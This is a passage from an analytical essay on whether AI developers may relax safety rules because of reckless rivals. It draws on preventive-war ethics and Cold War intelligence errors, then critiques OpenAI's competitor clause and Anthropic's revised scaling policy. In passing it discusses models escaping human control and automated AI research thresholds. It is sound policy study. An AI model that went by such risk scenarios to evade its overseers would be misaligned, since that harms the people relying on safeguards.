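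American restraint appears to have done the United States little harm. The country could not have answered a biological attack in kind, but it had nuclear weapons, and no such attack came. A matching programme would not have protected anyone from Soviet germs, though vaccines and early detection might have, and the convention allowed work on both. More weapons laboratories would also have raised the risk of an accident like the one in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Restraint did little harm largely because the United States had another deterrent, so the episode is weaker evidence about a developer with no other protection against its rival. Advanced AI, unlike anthrax, might also help to defend against a rival that has it.

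The Soviets also believed that their rival was ahead and would cheat, which Belfield thinks was at least part of the reason for their programme. If so, Soviet leaders could have appealed to the broad reading as sincerely as any careful AI developer. Nixon had publicly renounced the weapons, but they did not believe him, so a developer that keeps its rules cannot count on its rival noticing. Belfield also suggests that officials, soldiers and factories with a stake in the programme affected how Soviet leaders saw the need for it. A developer that suspects its rival therefore has to ask who inside its own organisation would benefit if the suspicion were true.

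### Luban's case against a general permission

A developer that stops its rival from building a dangerous system resembles a country that attacks to remove a future threat. Ethicists of war call such an attack preventive, whereas a preemptive attack responds to one that is imminent or already under way. David Luban's *Preventive War* (2004) considers whether a moral rule should permit preventive war, and reworks the philosopher Michael Walzer's arguments in explicitly rule-consequentialist terms.

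The case for preventive war is that the attacker is defending something worth defending, such as its own security, and that fighting now is better than fighting later. Luban thinks both claims are sometimes true, but that states still should not go to war because of them, since a rule allowing this would cause far too many wars. He judges a rule by what would happen if most states followed it most of the time. He says that if he assumed every state always followed it, the best rule would probably be pacifism. Hooker assumes 90% acceptance of a rule, rather than full acceptance, for much the same reason.

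A general permission to wage preventive war would make a great many wars legitimate. Luban cites Henry Kissinger's warning that India and Pakistan could each use it to justify attacking the other, and adds that during the Cold War it would have justified a nuclear first strike by whichever superpower had a temporary advantage. The permission would also apply where judgement is least reliable, since reasonable people disagree about distant threats and few think clearly when so much is at stake. Even the leaders of the threatening state may not know what they will want in a few years, and once the war has started, nobody can find out whether the forecast was right.

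Luban's last objection to honest use of the permission is that it would create new threats. Each rival would know that the other might attack at any time, based on a calculation that outsiders could not predict. That would make each dangerous to the other, and the rule would then entitle both to attack. Shue (2005), in *Preemption, Prevention and Predation*, describes this as a virtuous circle turning into a vicious one. While states generally do not strike first, waiting is usually safe, and each side has less reason to fear an attack because it knows that the other feels safe. A permission to strike first makes waiting dangerous for both. Waiting would likewise be dangerous for AI developers who accepted a permission to sabotage reckless rivals.

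Luban gives less weight to the danger that dishonest governments would exaggerate threats, because he asks whether preventive war is permissible when states act in good faith. Hooker counts foreseeable misuse against a rule, so someone who follows him should give that danger more weight than Luban does.

### The exception for rogue states

Defenders of preventive war argue that Britain and France might have prevented the Second World War if they had attacked Germany in the 1930s, before it finished rearming. Luban takes this seriously, but he thinks the example depends on what everyone could have known about Hitler, who had praised aggression in print, used violence at home from the start of his career and rearmed openly. He would therefore allow preventive war against a rogue state that poses a serious threat, but only the threatened country may wage it. The danger must also be physical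 rather than economic, and the target's deliberate conduct must be what makes it serious.

Shue makes a similar exception for what he calls predatory terrorists, who will try to kill their enemies whatever those enemies do, so threatening them cannot provoke them further. But he warns that others may replace those who die, and that careless targeting gives people who had posed no danger a reason to strike first.

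A careful AI developer might say that its rival is like this and will race whatever anyone else does. Shue's reasoning would then remove one objection to acting against the rival, which is that the rival might respond by becoming more dangerous. It gives much less support to racing, because racing would still make the developer's own system more dangerous.

### Iraq in 2003

The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003, mainly on the grounds that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding a nuclear programme. His record was much worse than reckless, since he had invaded two neighbouring countries, used chemical weapons against Iranians and Iraqi Kurds, and hidden weapons from inspectors. Yet American-led investigators concluded in 2004 that he had ended his nuclear programme and destroyed his chemical stockpile in 1991. The war killed well over 100,000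 people.

In March 2004, Luban already thought it clear that Iraq had possessed no large arsenal and that American leaders had claimed otherwise in bad faith. He treats these as separate points, because leaders can be honestly mistaken, or dishonest but right by luck. His exception for rogue states probably doesn't cover the Iraq war in any case, because it allows a country to attack only if that country is itself under threat. Shue nonetheless reads Luban as largely defending the Bush administration's policy, presumably because Luban allows some preventive wars.

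The invasion also fails the narrow reading, even if we assume that the leaders were honest and the feared weapons were grave enough to justify a war. United Nations inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no stockpiles. Hans Blix, who led them, told the Security Council in March 2003 that they would need months, not years, to finish. Waiting for them to check the evidence would have been a much less harmful way to deal with the threat. On the broad reading, Saddam's record would have been enough to justify the invasion. The mistake was to infer from his past actions that he was about to do something worse.

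### Which wartime rules should have exceptions

Luban asks when states may start a war, while Richard Brandt's *Utilitarianism and the Rules of War* (1972) is about how they may fight one. The prevent-disaster clause goes back to Brandt. He looked for the rules that rational people would choose if they did not know the facts that would let them favour their own country. He thought they would reject any rule against using the force a country needed to win a serious war, because no country would keep such a rule.

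Murdering prisoners hardly ever helps an army win a war, so Brandt's rules forbid it without an exception for military necessity. Limits on bombing cities can make a war harder to win, so he allows exceptions to them. He permits an attack only if the value of victory to everyone concerned, multiplied by how much the attack raises the chance of victory, is greater than the expected harm to both sides. The evidence for this must also be reasonably solid, given the stakes.

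We can sort a developer's rules in the same way. Telling a regulator the truth about a failed test will rarely decide a race, so a ban on lying about tests needs no exception for reckless rivals. A rule that delays a release for six months might decide the race, and for rules like that, Brandt's formula supports only part of the narrow reading. It requires good evidence, but it does not require that breaking the rule would *probably* prevent the disaster, because a small increase in the chance of victory can be enough if victory is valuable enough. When human survival is at stake, only the requirement of good evidence would restrain a developer.

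### Why famous mistakes are a poor sample

Belfield lists another false alarm from the 1950s, the "bomber gap". American intelligence expected hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers, and the United States built a fleet of more than 2,500. The Soviets had 30 of their new M-4 bombers in 1956 and produced only 93 in total.

But governments also underestimate their rivals. American officials expected the Soviets to take a decade to build an atomic bomb, but the Soviets took four years. Neville Chamberlain's government thought too well of Hitler. When a reader objected that Belfield's main examples all showed governments overestimating a rival, Belfield agreed that they could not show which mistake is more common. He had meant them as cautionary tales, to prompt people to check whether they are really in a race.

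Cases become famous partly because somebody made a terrible mistake. Suppose leaders raise a hundred alarms about rivals, and 20 of them are false. If historians write well-known books about half of the false alarms but only a tenth of the true ones, readers will have heard of ten mistakes and eight correct judgements. They will conclude that most alarms are false, although 80% were true. Successful prevention is especially easy to miss because the disaster that would have shown it was necessary never happens.

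So we cannot use these cases to estimate the error rates needed to compare the codes. They are better evidence of how people make mistakes. In both American races, people with little information relied on assumptions about the enemy's character, and the work continued after the reason for it had gone. The second pattern seems more robust, since it does not depend on how often the original alarm is false.

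### From governments to companies

The argument against a general permission for preventive war is even stronger when applied to an AI company that wants to sabotage its rival. An elected government that starts a war by mistake must answer to its voters, but nobody elected the company's executives. International law also allows states to use force in self-defence and gives companies no such right.

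Luban's exception also fits AI poorly. He limits it to the country under threat, which keeps the number of possible attackers small. An uncontrolled AI system could threaten everybody, so every developer could claim to be the threatened party, and each additional claimant would make a mistaken attack more likely because of the unilateralist's curse. His requirement of deliberate conduct is also a poor fit, because a careless company deliberately skips its tests but, unlike Hitler, doesn't want the catastrophe that might follow.

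Companies have some advantages in judging a rival, since they can test its released models, read its research and hire its former employees. But they have no spy satellites, and they cannot easily see its unreleased systems or its internal safety work. Belfield suggests watching for scientists who stop publishing and tracking where computing power is and how developers use it. These signs can show how fast a rival is moving, but they are much weaker evidence of how careful it is, since a careful company and a reckless one may buy the same chips. The rival's own announcements are no more reliable, because a company that wants to impress investors has a reason to exaggerate its progress, just as Khrushchev did.

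A company also profits from winning. The same people may forecast the danger from the rival, decide how to respond, and own shares that rise if they race. In 1960 the American government at least heard from agencies with conflicting interests, and the Army and Navy gave the most accurate estimates of Soviet missiles. A company that wanted a comparable check would have to pay for a forecast from people who gain nothing if it wins, and have them update it at fixed intervals. It would also have to let employees tell one another when they thought the reason for racing had gone, which Rotblat could not do.

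## What AI companies' own policies say about reckless competitors

OpenAI and Anthropic have both decided in advance what a rival's recklessness would allow them to do. Their voluntary safety policies contain competitor clauses, which make a company's safeguards or pauses depend on what other developers do. These clauses show what an exception for reckless rivals looks like when the companies that would use it also draft it, though neither company argues in Hooker's terms or set out to write part of a moral code. Anthropic has widened its exception twice since 2023.

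### OpenAI's permission to lower its safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with "severe harm", meaning harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI requires strong safeguards before it releases a model with "High" capability, such as one that could help a novice make a known biological weapon. For a model with "Critical" capability, such as one that could fully automate AI research, it also requires them during development. In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified the safeguards for Critical models, and it promised to halt development at that level until it had specified them.

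The competitor clause covers a rival that develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it could then lower the safeguards it requires for the same kind of capability, but only if it meets four requirements:

- It has rigorously confirmed that a rival has done this.
- It publicly acknowledges that it is making the change.
- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
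- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

The clause applies only to something a rival has already done, so a prediction is not enough. The US Air Force's 1960 forecast of Soviet missiles would not have met that standard. OpenAI announced the policy in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), where it said it would confirm that the risks had actually changed before adjusting anything. Outsiders can test the safeguards on a released model, but confirming how a rival handles a model it uses only internally would be much harder.

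The clause also limits how far standards can fall, because OpenAI has to stay more protective than the rival. Suppose safeguards were scored from 0 to 100, and OpenAI is at 90 when a rival releases a dangerous model at 40. OpenAI could drop to 41. Other companies with the same clause could also drop to 41, but none could go below the rival. In public goods games, contributions decline because people give slightly less than the others did, whereas companies with this clause would always do slightly more than the rival. Even so, the most reckless developer would set the standard for everyone. If it dropped to 20, the others could drop to 21.

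The requirement about overall risk is weaker, because small increases add up. If the total risk is 20% and five developers each add one percentage point, the total rises to 25%. Each developer could honestly judge that its own increase made no meaningful difference, especially if it measured that increase against a total the others had already raised.

OpenAI's stated reason for the clause is that a careless rival could limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards reduce the risk. This is closer to Parfit's suggestion that people need not make sacrifices that do no good than to an exception for preventing disaster, since OpenAI doesn't argue that weaker safeguards would prevent one. How well the argument works depends on the danger. If a rival releases a model that will teach anyone to make a deadly virus, OpenAI prevents few attacks by refusing to teach the same thing, because an attacker can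 use the rival's model. But if OpenAI's own model might escape human control, safeguards on that model protect people however careless the rival is. The clause covers AI that improves itself as well as weapons and hacking, so it would let OpenAI lower its safeguards on self-improving AI, where the argument for doing so is weak.

For most of the requirements, OpenAI also judges for itself whether it has met them. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders can reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The group can take rivals into account without using the clause, because the "baseline risk" from other companies' models is one of the things it considers when deciding whether ordinary safeguards are good enough. A rival's carelessness could therefore influence a decision that OpenAI never has to announce as an adjustment, whereas invoking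 the clause would leave a record because OpenAI has promised to acknowledge it publicly.

### How Anthropic's exception grew

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. The company committed to pausing if its models were about to reach a new level of danger and the required safeguards were not ready. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that this commitment always had an exception.

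In 2023, Anthropic's exception was for an "extreme emergency". Its example was a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent unless someone stopped it. The example also assumed that AI would help with the defence. This is close to the narrow reading in requiring that the catastrophe be likely and that AI be useful against it.

The second version, from October 2024, made the exception much easier to invoke. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. The other developer no longer had to be a bad actor, and Anthropic could act on a forecast. Anthropic also promised to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. Apart from that promise, the exception was close to the broad reading, in which a rival's weak safeguards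 are enough.

Version 3.0, from February 2026, went further by making the exception the default. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start with a high level of future safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not match them. It now starts with a lower level and promises to go higher only if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead.

All this happened without the emergency the exception was meant for. Anthropic wrote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for. One company's history cannot show how exceptions usually develop, but this one fits the rule consequentialist's worry that an exception written for rare disasters will not stay rare. It also suggests that an exception can expand through revision as well as misuse.

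### Anthropic's reasons for version 3.0

Anthropic describes a collective action problem, in which the total danger depends on what many developers do. If one developer paused to install safeguards while others continued without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic concludes that this could leave the world less safe than if the careful developer had kept going.

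This argument combines two claims. The first is that pausing alone achieves little. That is true in Polborn's model, where the least careful developer determines the danger, but not in Gan's, where one lab's restraint makes everyone safer. The second is that pausing does harm because the world loses a careful developer's research and influence. This claim is closer to an appeal to disaster, since it implies that keeping the rule makes a catastrophe more likely. Gan's model can't be used to refute it, because the model leaves out research that a lab can do only at the frontier. Anthropic does not estimate in its policy how much safety would be lost.

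The collective action problem cannot be the whole reason for the change. The 2024 version already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival acted recklessly, so the company could have kept its commitment to pause and waited to see whether it needed the exception. Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in a post published with the new policy:

- Its danger thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.
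- Governments had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness than about safety.
- Some of the safeguards it would eventually need might be impossible for one company. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, which judged that security strong enough to stop the most capable states from stealing a model was "currently not possible".

The last reason is the strongest. A company that promises to pause until it has safeguards that nobody can build has promised to stop indefinitely. Some people would welcome that, and a rule consequentialist might find that the best code requires it. But stopping indefinitely is a much larger commitment than waiting for engineers to finish a known task, and a company that didn't realise it was promising this has a good reason to say so.

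Williams and Freund also report the argument that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have meant very costly safeguards or a pause. This could have misled the public about the risk. Foreseeable misuse counts against a code in Hooker's theory, so the argument also weighs against a strict rule there. An alternative remedy would be to let someone outside the company decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

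### Three scenarios and the one they leave out

An appendix to version 3.0 describes how Anthropic will respond to competitors in three scenarios. Anthropic kept these scenarios in version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which the policy defines by a threshold for automating AI research. A company reaches this threshold when AI could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or when AI's contribution to research seems to be doubling the pace of progress.

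| Scenario | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay its own AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has done so |
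| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

None of these scenarios covers a rival that is close behind and has weak safeguards, which is the careful developer's situation. Anthropic promises neither to delay nor to race in that case. In April 2026 it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the scenarios do not cover. It could keep that promise without pausing. Anthropic (2026) explained in its version log that it had always been free to pause and was only making this clearer.

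The second scenario no longer applies to Anthropic if even one competitor is careless. Suppose that six competitors each have an independent 90% chance of being able to show that they have contained the risk. Even in this mostly careful industry, the promise would apply only about half the time, because the chance that all six can show it is 53% (0.9<sup>6</sup>).

The scenarios also reverse the narrow reading's treatment of evidence. On the narrow reading, a developer needs good evidence before it may relax a rule, and if it cannot tell what its rival is doing, it keeps the rule. In Anthropic's scenarios, a stricter rule applies only when the company has clear or strong evidence. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which scenario it is in, and it has made no firm promise for those cases. In the first scenario, the duty to delay begins only when Anthropic has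 clear evidence of its lead, but it ends as soon as the company no longer believes the lead is significant. That belief could be sincere but mistaken. During the supposed missile gap, American officials sincerely believed they had lost a lead they in fact held.

### The clauses and the four conditions

If Anthropic judges the risk from the whole industry to be high but still decides to go ahead, it may argue that its own systems add little to a danger that others create anyway. The policy calls this a marginal risk analysis. It is the closest thing in version 3.4 to an exception for reckless rivals, and the table compares it with OpenAI's clause.

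| Condition of the narrow reading | OpenAI's 2025 clause | Anthropic's marginal risk analysis, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| The threatened harm is grave enough | Met. The rival's system could contribute to thousands of deaths or comparably severe damage | Met. Anthropic has judged the industry's catastrophic risk to be high |
| Relaxing the rule would probably prevent the harm | Not required. The change only has to avoid a meaningful increase in risk | Not required. Anthropic has to describe the benefits of continuing, "if any" |
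| No less harmful means exists | Partly required. OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival, but need not try other measures first | Partly required. Anthropic must report how it has pressed for regulation, but need not show that this has failed |
| Others can check the evidence | Partly required. OpenAI must announce the change and support its comparison with the rival, but makes the judgement about overall risk itself | Partly required. Anthropic must publish its reasoning, with redactions, and outside review is compulsory only in some cases |

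Neither company requires that breaking the rule prevent a disaster, which is the point of the prevent-disaster clause. The requirement is absent because both companies ask whether a safeguard is still worth the burden when others have abandoned it, not whether dropping it would save anyone. A company therefore cannot cite either company's clause as an example of the prevent-disaster clause. A developer that wants to argue that its progress will stop the rival from causing a catastrophe has to make that case separately.

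Both clauses require more evidence than the broad reading does. When a comparison with competitors plays a major part in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must both approve it. In other cases, the chief executive and one other officer can decide. This is a sensible precaution, since people are most likely to fool themselves when they excuse their own conduct by pointing to someone else's. But it may be weaker than it sounds. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz read the documents for Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public and concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

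### Revising a policy, breaking a promise and endangering people

Suppose a company's policy forbids it to release a model until a certain safeguard works. If the company releases the model early while that policy stands, it breaks a promise. If it first announces a new policy without that rule, it has revised a voluntary policy, but the people the safeguard would have protected face the same danger.

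Critics of the third version of Anthropic's policy have made all three kinds of complaint, which need different answers. Revising the policy was not in itself a breach, because Anthropic had said from the start that it would keep updating it. As Williams and Freund stress, the revision also did not lower Anthropic's existing safeguards, including those against people who want help making chemical or biological weapons, and Anthropic promised to maintain them whatever its competitors do.

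The complaint about promising is more serious. Anthropic had described the policy as "a public commitment" not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Many people took this to be binding, although a footnote contained the exception. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct that impression, and that some people have since lost trust in its commitments. A company does wrong when it lets others rely on a mistaken belief about what it has promised, even if a footnote stated the exception. The damage also extends beyond Anthropic, because eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks, and these have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

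Williams and Freund think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a commitment to pause would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps government action. A risk report that admits the danger and defends the release anyway will not cause the same reaction. They were less worried about this than other critics were, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause.

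Their overall view became more favourable as they studied the policy. They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept its commitment and paused. It could have kept the commitment but used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even if it wasn't. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why. They prefer the last option because they think it is better to be honest than to keep a promise on paper that nobody intends to honour.

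Williams and Freund are right that honesty is better than a hidden exception, but that does not show that continuing is better than pausing. They largely accept Anthropic's view that a company that paused would fall behind and be unable to do its safety research, which is the point in dispute. The temptation to understate the risk also remains, since version 3.4 still allows Anthropic to justify a decision by comparing itself with others. They also identify commitments Anthropic could have made without depending on anyone else, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or a rule that the board must approve the release of very capable models.

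They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. Companies do borrow from one another's safety policies. OpenAI notes in its framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. If good practices can spread this way, weaker commitments probably can too.

### The first test of the new policy

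Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on November 10 Anthropic announced in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold for highly capable models. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The company judged, though with uncertainty, that its newest released model had not met the threshold. It did not say in the filing which future models it meant or when they would arrive.

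Anthropic made this announcement after it had dropped the commitment to pause. The timing proves little, because we would expect it if the old policy had discouraged the company from admitting that a model was dangerous, but also if AI research had sped up during 2026.

Only part of the evidence behind the announcement is public. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had studied confidential data from the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR used figures in the private version of the risk report to calculate that progress was 1.97 times as fast as the baseline, just below the threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still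 leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

METR could not publish Anthropic's forecasts for future models because Anthropic redacted them. Anthropic said its redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a fair reason, and it creates a difficulty for the narrow reading, because a developer in a race may be unable to show the public its evidence without helping the rival it is worried about. Confidential review by an organisation such as METR is a reasonable compromise, provided that the company cannot hide the reviewer's disagreement. METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

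On November 30, Anthropic delayed its latest model by six weeks to develop new protections. Amodei said the delay could last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described this as a pause in the general release of new advanced models, meant to let safety measures keep up with development.

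The delay is some evidence that a company can hold back in a competitive market without first getting its rivals to agree, and that the sentence about pausing was not only for show. But six weeks is short, and a company that pauses general release can keep training models and using them internally. Much of the danger from AI that speeds up its own development arises during this internal work, before release. The delay is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if safety required it to stop development for a year while a reckless rival caught up.

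### Common rules instead of private exceptions

Williams and Freund also concluded from Anthropic's argument that a company should campaign hard for rules that bind everyone if it believes no company can reasonably hold back alone. In early 2026, they thought Anthropic was campaigning less than its own argument required. Their criticism has less force after Amodei's two essays on slowing down. In the November essay, he outlined a law that would require risk assessment, testing, auditing, and evaluators working inside companies. It would also limit development speed to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and would govern the pace more generally. He still opposes a general pause, although he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

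Amodei also argues that a company can improve its competitors by example. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and reports that those companies soon become more interested in those practices. This is his own account, but the mechanism is plausible. It gives a careful developer a reason to keep its safety rules when rivals are careless, because a company can't attract recruits with a practice it has dropped.

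Critics doubt that the example outweighs the harm of competing. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, is among those who condemn Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can lead the race to better safety, and that this draws others into both races. If he is right that its safety standards are still woefully inadequate, the safety gains are too small to justify drawing others into the race to superintelligence.

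Amodei concedes in a footnote that the strategy also works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead, though less powerfully. This helps his critics, because a company that can influence others from second place does not need to weaken its safeguards to stay first. He could reply that a company has to stay close to the front for others to copy it. That may be true, but it supports keeping up at the speed its safeguards allow rather than trying to win.

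The company's investors may see the matter differently. As Mowshowitz reads the share documents, Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. He also concludes that, apart from admitting outside evaluators, Anthropic does not intend to slow down unless the whole industry does. A company in this position has a strong financial reason to conclude that its competitors are reckless and that holding back alone would achieve nothing. Both conclusions might be correct, but they should come from people who do not profit from them.

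Anthropic's policy may soon change again. The company's policy page, updated on December 2, still listed version 3.4 as current (Anthropic, 2026). But in October the company published a roadmap promising another policy framework, on the pace of development, by January 15, 2027. *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the framework would treat the speed of research separately from whether a particular model is safe to release.
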